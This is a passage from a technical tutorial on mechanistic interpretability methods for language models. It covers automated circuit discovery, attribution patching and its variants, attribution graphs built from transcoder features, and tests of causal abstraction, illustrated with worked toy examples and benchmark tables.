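In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues automated the backward trace that earlier researchers had carried out by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the complete graph and visits its nodes in order from the output to the input. For each connection into a node, it does the following:

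1. Give the node the sender's value from the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the output distribution is from the full model's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the connection. It then stays corrupted in all later tests.

On the year task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 connections. Earlier manual work had found all of them, and they covered all five component types in the known circuit. ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. On two small transformers compiled from programs, it did poorly when it used values from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when it used zeros.

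ACDC scores every connection by its effect on the final output. It therefore deletes an early cause whose effect has shrunk below τ by the time it reaches the output, even if that cause strongly affects the next component, as the number detectors in Pythia may do. When a component has lost all its outgoing connections, ACDC also deletes its incoming ones, because they can no longer affect the output.

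If two components feed an OR gate, ACDC removes the first connection it tests, because the other is enough to preserve the output, and then keeps the second. This is better than noising each input separately, which finds neither, but the connection ACDC keeps depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues tested senders in later layers first.

The boulder example shows how the rule can discard the start of a chain. As before, B = A and Y = 1 − A(1 − B). A and B are both 1 on the clean run and both 0 on the corrupted run.

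| Connection tested | A as Y receives it | B as Y receives it | Y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | Keep |
| A → Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | Delete |
| A → B | 0 | 0 | 1 | Delete |

The remaining circuit contains only B → Y, so the hiker survives by ducking, but nothing makes the hiker duck. Because the graph no longer includes the danger, ducking no longer affects whether the hiker survives, but ACDC doesn't retest that connection.

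### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces the separate runs with a linear approximation. Let m(a) be the output measurement as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt fixed and everything downstream free to respond. A patch changes a to a + δ. If δ is small,

m(a + δ) − m(a) ≈ δ · g,

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes as we change each number in a. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, finds g for every component in one backward pass. We therefore need only a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run estimates denoising, and taking it on the clean run estimates noising.

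Nanda calculated that patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, making it 30,000 times faster. In GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task, the estimates were close to the exact results for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. With layer normalisation, the size of a change relative to the rest of the stream matters, and replacing the whole stream is a relatively large change. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and there is little reason to expect a network to behave linearly between two different words.

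Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the method to connections, as edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the connection from u to v is

score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input).

Because v's input is the sum of its senders' outputs, the gradient is the same for every sender, and each connection needs only one more dot product. The score estimates the effect of sending u's corrupted value only to v and recomputing everything after v.

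### One gradient for all routes

By the chain rule, the gradient at a component is a sum over every route from that component to the output, and each route contributes the product of the slopes along it. The backward pass computes this sum without listing the routes. At each component, it adds the gradients from everything that reads the component's output and passes the total further back. One pass can therefore cover the 1.8 trillion routes from a first-layer head in a 12-layer model.

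The sum also doesn't show how much each route contributes. In the path patching example, r = 2s and y = 3r − 2s, so the route through r has a slope of 6, the direct route has a slope of −2, and the gradient at s is 4. EAP separates these two routes because it scores s → r and s → y individually, but it separates routes only by their first step. If the signal from r later splits into two opposing routes, the score for s → r adds their effects together.

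In a linear network, this cancellation is accurate, because an exact patch would give the same total. In a nonlinear network, the slopes can cancel even when the effects don't. Suppose y = s² − 2s, and noising lowers s from 1 to 0. At s = 1, the slopes of the two routes, s² and −2s, are 2 and −2, so the estimated effect is 0. The exact patch raises y from −1 to 0. The estimate misses this because it assumes that the squared route lowers y by 2, when it lowers y by only 1. Components in early layers have the most routes to the output, so they have the most opportunities for this kind of error.

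The scores of components in different layers also overlap. If an early head affects the output through a later one, that effect counts towards both scores. Nanda notes that we can add the scores of heads within a layer to get the layer's score, but we can't do the same across layers.

### When the gradient is zero

The ReLU example from the first section shows a different failure. Let c = ReLU(2a − b), where b is 1 on both prompts, and a is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. On the corrupted run, 2a − b is −1, so c is 0 and stays at 0 if a increases slightly. The gradient is therefore zero, and attribution patching estimates an effect of zero for a. But denoising a raises 2a − b to 1, which raises c from 0 to 1.

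This is called saturation, and attention heads are prone to it. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to its query hardly move that attention, although a large change might redirect it completely.

The gradient can also detect heads that the exact patch misses. Nanda found that the responses of backup heads in GPT-2 small cancel out over the full step from corrupted to clean, but not partway along it. The gradient therefore marks these heads as important even when their compensation leaves the exact result unchanged. This is useful for finding them, but the size and sign of their scores mean little.

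### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, uses integrated gradients to address saturation. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean states instead of taking it at one point. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 0 until a reaches 0.5 and 2 after that. The average over the full range is 1, which gives the correct effect. Averaging over only five points, at a = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, gives 1.2.

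EAP-IG has two common versions. EAP-IG-inputs runs the model on several blends (usually five) of the two prompts' token embeddings. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations at each layer in turn, which multiplies the number of runs by the number of layers.

Because EAP-IG-inputs moves every component at once, it doesn't estimate the effect of patching one component alone. Suppose Y = AB, and A and B both rise from 0 to 1. Noising A has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0. The gradient for A is B, which averages 0.5 along the path, so A and B each receive half of the interaction. Zhang and Wang object that such scores mix a component's own effect with its interactions. This mixing may be an advantage when looking for early causes, which denoising mostly misses.

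### Changing the backward pass

AtP*, from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), makes two changes to attribution patching. For queries and keys, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them, which removes the error from saturated attention. It also reduces cancellation by repeating the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. In the example y = s² − 2s, blocking the squared route leaves an estimate of 2, so s no longer scores zero. Because the average uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether s raises or lowers the output.

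Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), needs about as much compute as ordinary attribution patching but replaces the slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output among earlier components by fixed rules. For a nonlinear unit, for example, the coefficient can be the unit's output divided by its input. This reduces the noise from slopes that hold only very close to the current activation. It would not help in the ReLU example, because a unit with an output of zero also has a ratio of zero.

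### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor series:

m(a + δ) − m(a) ≈ δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to the activation. They never have to build the matrix, because one more backward pass gives the product Hδ. For y = s² − 2s, the second derivative is 2 and δ is −1, so the correction is 1 and the estimate becomes exact. The ReLU example has no curvature at a = 0, so a single correction does nothing. Splitting the patch into several smaller steps, and taking a new gradient and correction at each one, helps with both saturation and large changes.

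They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far larger than with no correction.

The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. The last column is for integrated gradients applied to each head separately, with ten points.

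| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, year task | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow |
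| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too slow |

On Pythia-410M, the patch changes the activations so much that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. The results for facts are harder to explain. With enough points, integrated gradients for a single head should converge on the exact effect, but the error for Gemma stays above 40%. Using 35 points instead of 10 on Pythia's indirect object task did not help either, leaving an error of 18.5%. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or part of the error does not come from approximating a curve.

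Head 4.11, several steps back in GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect object task, is one of the heads that attribution patching missed. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate token head, though Wang and colleagues had identified it as a previous token head. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, and one second-order step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Nanda suggests using attribution patching to choose a shortlist of heads and then checking them with exact patches. A shortlist of the 20 heads that attribution patching ranked highest would have left out 4.11, so the exact patches would not have tested it.

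To find such cases, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. The ratio for head 4.11 was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. They propose correcting only the flagged components to save time, but computing the ratio already requires the correction, so this saves no time with a single step. The ratio is more useful for deciding which components need several steps or an exact patch.

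Zhang and Wang also compared one correction with AtP* on Pythia-410M. For attention heads, the error was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with the correction. For MLP neurons, measured before their nonlinearity, the corresponding errors were 35.2%, 33.8% and 11.7%. They had to write their own version of AtP*, and they describe its gradient-blocking step as a response to changes in a unit's activation region rather than as a way to separate layers. The original AtP* may therefore be more accurate than these figures suggest.

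### Rankings on the benchmark

Accurate scores for single components need not produce the best circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Brunello and colleagues used to test IPE. They take the highest-scoring connections at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, replace everything else with values from a corrupted prompt and compute

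faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing intact)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing intact)).

One score, the performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and rewards methods that find components that help the behaviour. The other, the distance from the full model, is the area between the curve and 1, and also rewards finding components that work against the behaviour. The table gives this distance for some of the methods, and lower is better. "Multiple choice" means simple questions about the colour of an object, and "science" means easy school science questions.

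| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Gemma-2, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
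| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best on average across both scores, although EAP-IG-activations often finds circuits that behave more like the full model. Circuits built from whole components score badly, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections.

Exact patching can rank connections less accurately than the methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, then measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the rest. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and exact patching 0.28, where guessing would score about 0.5. They suggest two reasons for exact patching's low score. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each connection with all the others intact,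 so it may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. EAP has the second weakness too, so the number of examples probably explains part of the gap between them.

Zhang and Wang later ran their correction on six of the benchmark's combinations of model and task. With five steps, it beat EAP and EAP-IG-inputs on both scores in five of the six. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, for example, its performance ratio was 2.24, compared with 1.83 for EAP-IG-inputs and 1.19 for EAP. The exception was the same task in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG-inputs reached 3.29 and the correction 2.15. These figures are best compared with one another, because Zhang and Wang's results for the older methods differ from the benchmark's. For example, EAP's distance on indirect objects in Qwen-2.5 was 0.04 in their runs and 0.16 in the benchmark.

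### Later tests on the indirect object circuit

The benchmark's results do not include ACDC, but Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compared it with the gradient methods on GPT-2 small in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They checked each method's 15 highest-ranked components against 15 heads from the published indirect object circuit. EAP and EAP-IG each found nine of the heads, and EAP-GP, which follows a path shaped by the model's own gradients instead of a straight line, found ten. ACDC found two and took 3,322 seconds, compared with 66 for EAP. Seth and colleagues attribute the low score to converting ACDC's list of connections into a fixed number of components, so the score is weak evidence about the search itself, but the conversion is less likely to explain the difference in time.

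In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to do without corrupted prompts. They take gradients with respect to the model's weights on 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each, and look for directions that the gradients share. Heads and MLP matrices score highly if they account for much of those shared directions. In GPT-2 small, their rankings of heads were about as good as those of EAP and EAP-IG on nine of twelve tasks, including indirect objects, subject–verb agreement and the capitals of countries. The rankings were somewhat worse on gendered pronouns, people's professions and a version of the year task with prices.

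Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings with all 26 heads of the indirect object circuit. The top ten heads from their method and from EAP-IG all belonged to the circuit, and their method ranked the name movers higher. But its average precision over the whole ranking was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the EAP methods and about 0.18 for chance. Most of the gap came from ranks 15 to 50, where the EAP methods found early causes that the shared directions had missed, namely induction and duplicate token heads. The contrast between prompts probably helps to reveal these heads, because the corrupted prompt changes the repetition they detect.

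## Graphs of learned features and influence summed over many steps

To follow a cause through several layers, we need intermediate components whose roles we can describe. Attention heads and neurons are often poor candidates because many of them do several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. The link into such a component may then involve one of its jobs, and the link out of it another. Splitting components into parts with one role each would make a chain easier to read and less likely to join unrelated links.

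### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the sum as

activation = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error,

where each v is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises active features, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. For Pythia 70M, Marks and colleagues used 64 features for every dimension of the activation, and the error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Crowdworkers rated the features as easier to interpret than neurons.

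A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation rather than describe a single state. This lets us calculate how strongly one transcoder feature drives a later one without passing through the MLP's own nonlinearity.

### Circuits scored by their effect on the output

Marks and colleagues treat autoencoder features and errors as nodes in the network's graph. They use gradients to estimate how much each node affects the output, discard those below a threshold, and then do the same for connections. For a connection from u to d,

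score(u → d) = (change in u) × (response of d to u) × (response of the output to d),

where both responses are gradients. Suppose u changes by 1, d rises by 4 for each unit of u, and the output rises by 0.01 for each unit of d. The score is 0.04, so a threshold of 0.1 removes the connection even though u has a strong effect on d. This is one way the succession feature in Pythia could have ended up without inputs.

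The score for a connection that skips a component needs a correction. If u affects d both directly and through a node m, the gradient from u to d includes both effects. Marks and colleagues subtract the product of the gradients along u → m → d, so that the score measures only the direct effect.

They tested the method on subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's preference for the right verb, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. For both figures, they left the earliest layers intact, because features there respond to particular words and may not carry over to new sentences. One circuit of 86 nodes was small enough to label by hand, though it preserved only 21% of the behaviour. One route through this circuit detects whether the subject is singular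 or plural and promotes matching verbs, and another carries that information to the end of the relative clause.

The comparison between features and neurons depends on which activations are treated as neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made circuits in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller. With relevance patching instead of integrated gradients, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour on the same agreement tasks. Circuits built from neurons can therefore be as small as those built from features, although they can still contain neurons with several roles.

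### Making direct effects linear

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, score each link by its effect on the next feature instead of the output. Their attribution graphs explain how a model chose one token on one prompt. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. They build a graph as follows:

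1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features. This gives the replacement model.
2. On the prompt under study, add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, as constants called error nodes.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from the original run.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, token embedding and error node on each later feature and on the logits.

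After step 1 alone, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions. After step 3, the replacement's outputs match the original's exactly on the prompt under study, but they may differ if we change something.

With the attention patterns frozen, heads copy fixed proportions of what they read. Everything between one feature and the next is then addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so

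direct effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The direct effects on t add up to its total input. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, below which the feature outputs zero.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and links with the least influence on the output. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. To rank the nodes, they need a measure that includes both direct and indirect influence.

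### Adding up routes of every length

They take the absolute value of each direct effect and divide it by the sum of the absolute effects on the same target. The results go into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source, so that a row lists the shares of one node's input. Multiplying A by itself adds up the routes with two steps, A³ adds up those with three, and so on. The influence over routes of every length is

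B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. We can check this by multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A, which cancels every term except I. The series ends because links only run forwards. Inverting one matrix therefore covers all the routes without listing them.

In the network used earlier for path patching, r = 2s, y = 3r − 2s and s = 1. The direct effects are 2 from s to r, 6 from r to y, and −2 from s to y. Since s is the only input to r, its share of the influence on r is 1. The direct effects of r and s on y have absolute sizes 6 and 2, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25.

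| Source and target | One step (A) | Two steps (A²) | Influence (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s → r | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r → y | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| s → y | 0.25 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 | 1 |

The influence of s on y is 1 because all of y's input traces back to s. If an error node had supplied half of r's input, the influence of s would be 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, and the error node would have the other 0.375.

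These numbers are shares of the input and don't measure how much y would change. Setting s to 0 lowers y by 4. If we change the last equation to y = 3r − 6s, the two routes cancel and setting s to 0 leaves y unchanged, but the influence of s is still 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. With signed weights, the sum over routes would be 2 × 3 − 6 = 0, which is the gradient and, in this linear example, the exact effect per unit of s.

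Absolute values have an advantage for finding early causes, because a feature stays in the graph even if its effects along different routes cancel at the output.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the changes in later features and the influence scores. Some of this agreement is expected because, as they explain, freezing attention nearly guarantees that the experiment will confirm direct links. They also made the same changes in the error-corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over the following layers, particularly in the size of the effects, so a long route in a graph is a hypothesis that needs testing in the original model.

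### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The other is a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin", which the model could have memorised.

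They grouped the features by hand and then intervened on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but not the Texas features.

To change the intermediate step, researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. So the answer depends on these intermediate features, but further tests are needed to establish that they represent the state and nothing else.

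The experiment on Dallas also tests the whole chain, which testing each link separately could not do. But neither experiment shows how much of the influence on the answer normally passes through the Texas features and how much through the shortcut. To separate the two, we could inhibit the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their original values, as in path patching.

Lindsey and colleagues also used interventions stronger than a simple ablation. They set inhibited features to a negative multiple of their original values, because setting them to zero is often too weak to change the answer. Like the negative doses in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, this removes the original signal and adds an opposite one, so it can exaggerate how much the model normally relies on the features.

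Arora and colleagues studied the same case in Llama-3.1-8B using ordinary neurons. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer. The two-step account therefore doesn't depend on a transcoder.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that other researchers can use to look for cases where the graphs fail on open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

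### What attribution graphs leave out

A graph built with frozen attention doesn't show why a head attends where it does. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can use induction to predict "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues' graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that the head attended there because "Aunt" came before "Sally". Such a graph would also miss a central step in the indirect object circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries.

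Two later methods address this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) identifies the signals that cause an attention head to attend to a token, using one run of the original model and no transcoder.

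Tracing stops at reconstruction errors because error nodes have no inputs. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also show only active features, so they omit any backup that stayed inactive. The same problem arises when one feature suppresses another. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we have to know that the features for being unable to answer are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues identified them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

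Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a stage at which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the original model has such a stage, the shorter graph gets the causal structure wrong.

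### Passing credit back through the original network

Some methods divide credit for an output among earlier components without training a second network. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, treat each head and MLP as a lookup that selects from a set of values and adds up what it selected. A head selects from token positions, and an MLP selects from its neurons. They start with each component's direct contribution to the logit and work backwards:

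1. Divide the component's credit among the positions or neurons that supplied its output.
2. Divide each share among the earlier components that caused that position or neuron to be selected. For a head, also give credit to those that supplied the value it copied.
3. Repeat until all the credit has reached the token embeddings.

The method splits a head's credit equally between its query, key and value inputs, so it follows the attention routes that attribution graphs leave out.

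Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions produces very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1, so they receive 10 and −9 times the credit being divided. Over several layers, these factors multiply. Chen, Plaat and van Stein therefore require the divisor to be at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. In this example that minimum is 15.2, which reduces the shares to 0.66 and −0.59. Without a minimum, their ranking of input tokens was no better than chance. But the two shares now add up to only 0.07, so most of the credit is lost at this step.

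On the year task in GPT-2 small, the method agreed most closely with path patching for neighbouring layers. With the first layer's components and the embeddings excluded, MLP 8 ranked first among the inputs to MLP 9, second among those to MLP 10, and 27th among those to MLP 11. The earlier work found that these MLPs rely on the ones before them as a group, so the low rank of the link from MLP 8 to MLP 11 is not necessarily an error. But a search that keeps only the top few inputs at each step would miss that link.

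Restricting the search to one token position is another way to miss early causes. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) also passes importance backwards from the output, but only at the final position, so it can't follow the indirect object signal back to the heads that act at the second "John".

### Contribution and causal effect

A component's contribution is the amount it added to a sum in the actual run, which can differ from its causal effect when there is a backup. In the earlier network with output p + b, where p = 1 and b = ReLU(1 − p), p contributes the whole output, but removing it leaves the output unchanged. Contribution is closer to what Hall calls production, and it correctly identifies p as the source of the output.

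Conversely, a component can contribute a lot on every prompt without having much to do with the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared indirect object prompts with controls in which no name repeats. The table gives each head's average share of the credit passed back from the S-inhibition heads.

| Head | Role in the published circuit | Name repeats | No name repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 4.39% | 0.21% |
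| 5.5 | Induction | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 10.82% | 14.65% |
| 0.11 | None | 13.86% | 14.40% |

The comparison separates heads 3.0 and 5.5 from head 0.11, which seems to contribute a similar amount whatever the prompt. But it would also rule out head 0.1, one of the senders that Wang and colleagues identified by path patching. A head can write different information on two prompts while contributing about the same amount, so the size of its contribution doesn't show the difference.

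In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) combines contributions with removal tests, counting each MLP neuron and each attention-head channel as a component. In 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Suppose the net is 1, made up of 8 for the token and 7 against it. Components that together contribute 0.9 account for 90% of the net, but only 6% of the absolute total of 15. Using the net instead of the absolute total reduces the count from thousands of components to dozens.

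In Oskin's main model, a version of GPT-2 small that he trained, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net influence. This alone is weak evidence that the others don't matter, because their large positive and negative contributions could cancel on this prompt but not on another. The interventions are more informative. Removing 13 selected components changed the prediction, while removing 13 random ones did not. Keeping only eight components at the final position still produced the same token, while keeping eight random ones never did in 115 tests.

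The eight components are only a partial explanation, because everything at earlier positions was still intact. An attention channel among them could copy information that many other components had already computed. Oskin therefore also traces the inputs of the selected components back through the network. In twelve models trained by other people, the expanded sets made up 1% to 3% of each model. He describes such a set as necessary but not sufficient for the prediction.

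### A map made by ablation

Another way to connect features is to ablate each one and measure the effect on all later ones. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this in Geneformer, a transformer whose input is the gene activity of a single cell. He ablated all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5, one at a time, and measured the effects on features in layers 6, 11 and 17. He kept an effect if it was larger than half a standard deviation and consistent enough across cells.

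The result was 1,393,850 links, an average of 343 per feature. Layer 6 received 49.8% of them, layer 11 received 31.8%, and layer 17 received 18.4%. Scoring each link at the later feature keeps causes that don't affect the output, but it makes the graph far too large to read. The test covered about 56 million pairs of features but used only 20 cells, so some links may not hold in other cells.

Eight of the 20 features with the most links had no biological label, which is close to the proportion among all features. Choosing only features that are easy to interpret would therefore have left out many of the most connected ones.

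Kendiukhov also ablated features in groups of three. The joint effect averaged about 0.59 times the sum of the separate effects, compared with 0.74 for pairs. He interprets this as redundancy and as evidence against AND-like combinations. But, as in the earlier examples of gates, ablating the inputs to an AND gate typically gives a joint effect smaller than the sum, while ablating redundant inputs to an OR gate gives a larger one. The results therefore fit redundancy no better than they fit features that depend on one another, or later features whose activity could not fall much further.

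A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), describes a chain in the same model. Ablating a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 lowered another DNA-damage feature in layer 5 by 3.84 standard deviations. Ablating the layer-5 feature lowered a cell-division feature in layer 17 by 2.66, and ablating the layer-0 feature lowered the same layer-17 feature by 2.30. In this case, the last feature in the chain does depend on the first. Kendiukhov calls the link from layer 0 to layer 17 a skip connection that bypasses layer 5, but the layer-5 feature was not held fixed during that test, so the drop of 2.30 may have passed largely through layer 5. Testing this would require ablating the layer-0 feature again while holding the layer-5 feature at its original value.

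## Testing a hypothesis about intermediate variables

Lindsey and colleagues first found the Texas features, then tested whether the model uses them to get from a city to its state. A researcher can instead start by writing down an algorithm for the task, then test whether the network carries it out. An algorithm predicts exactly what the output should become when an intermediate value changes, so one experiment can contradict it. But someone has to propose a full algorithm before studying the network, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that this limits the method to tasks for which such an algorithm is available.

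### Swapping one intermediate value

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network computes s = a + b and then s + c, and that a particular group of neurons holds s. To test it, we patch the activation of those neurons from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the output should equal the source's s plus the base's c, not just change.

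Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (5, 4, 4), for which s = 9. If the neurons hold s, the output after the swap should be 9 + 3 = 12.

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| Only a, only b or only c | 10, 8 or 7 |
| a + b | 12 |
| a + c | 11 |
| b + c | 9 |
| a + b + c | 13 |

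Some source inputs don't distinguish between these possibilities. Geiger and colleagues use (4, 5, 6), in which each number is 3 higher than in the base, so neurons holding a + c or b + c would also give 12. Their full test rules out these alternatives by requiring the right output for every pair of inputs, which is a million pairs for digits from 0 to 9.

### A chain of two steps

Now suppose the network adds four numbers, and the proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables:

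s = a + b

t = s + c

y = t + d.

On the base input (1, 2, 3, 4), s is 3, t is 6 and y is 10. On the source input (5, 4, 4, 8), s is 9 and t is 13. We can test each link separately and then the whole chain.

The last column of the table shows why we need both. Its network also computes a second copy of s, written s′, directly from a and b, and outputs y = t + d − (s − s′). The two copies are equal on every ordinary input, so the network adds correctly.

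| What we test | Change to the base run | Predicted y | Network with a spare copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| t → y | Set t to 13 | 17 | 17 |
| s → t | Set t to 12, the value it takes when s is 9, but leave s at 3 | 16 | 16 |
| s → t → y | Set s to 9 and let t respond | 16 | 10 |
| Other routes from s | Set s to 9 but hold t at 6 | 10 | 4 |

Both links pass their tests, but changing s has no effect on the output because the direct route from s cancels the route through t. In the algorithm, s affects y only through t, so holding t fixed while changing s should keep y at 10. Instead y falls to 4, which shows that the network also has a direct route from s.

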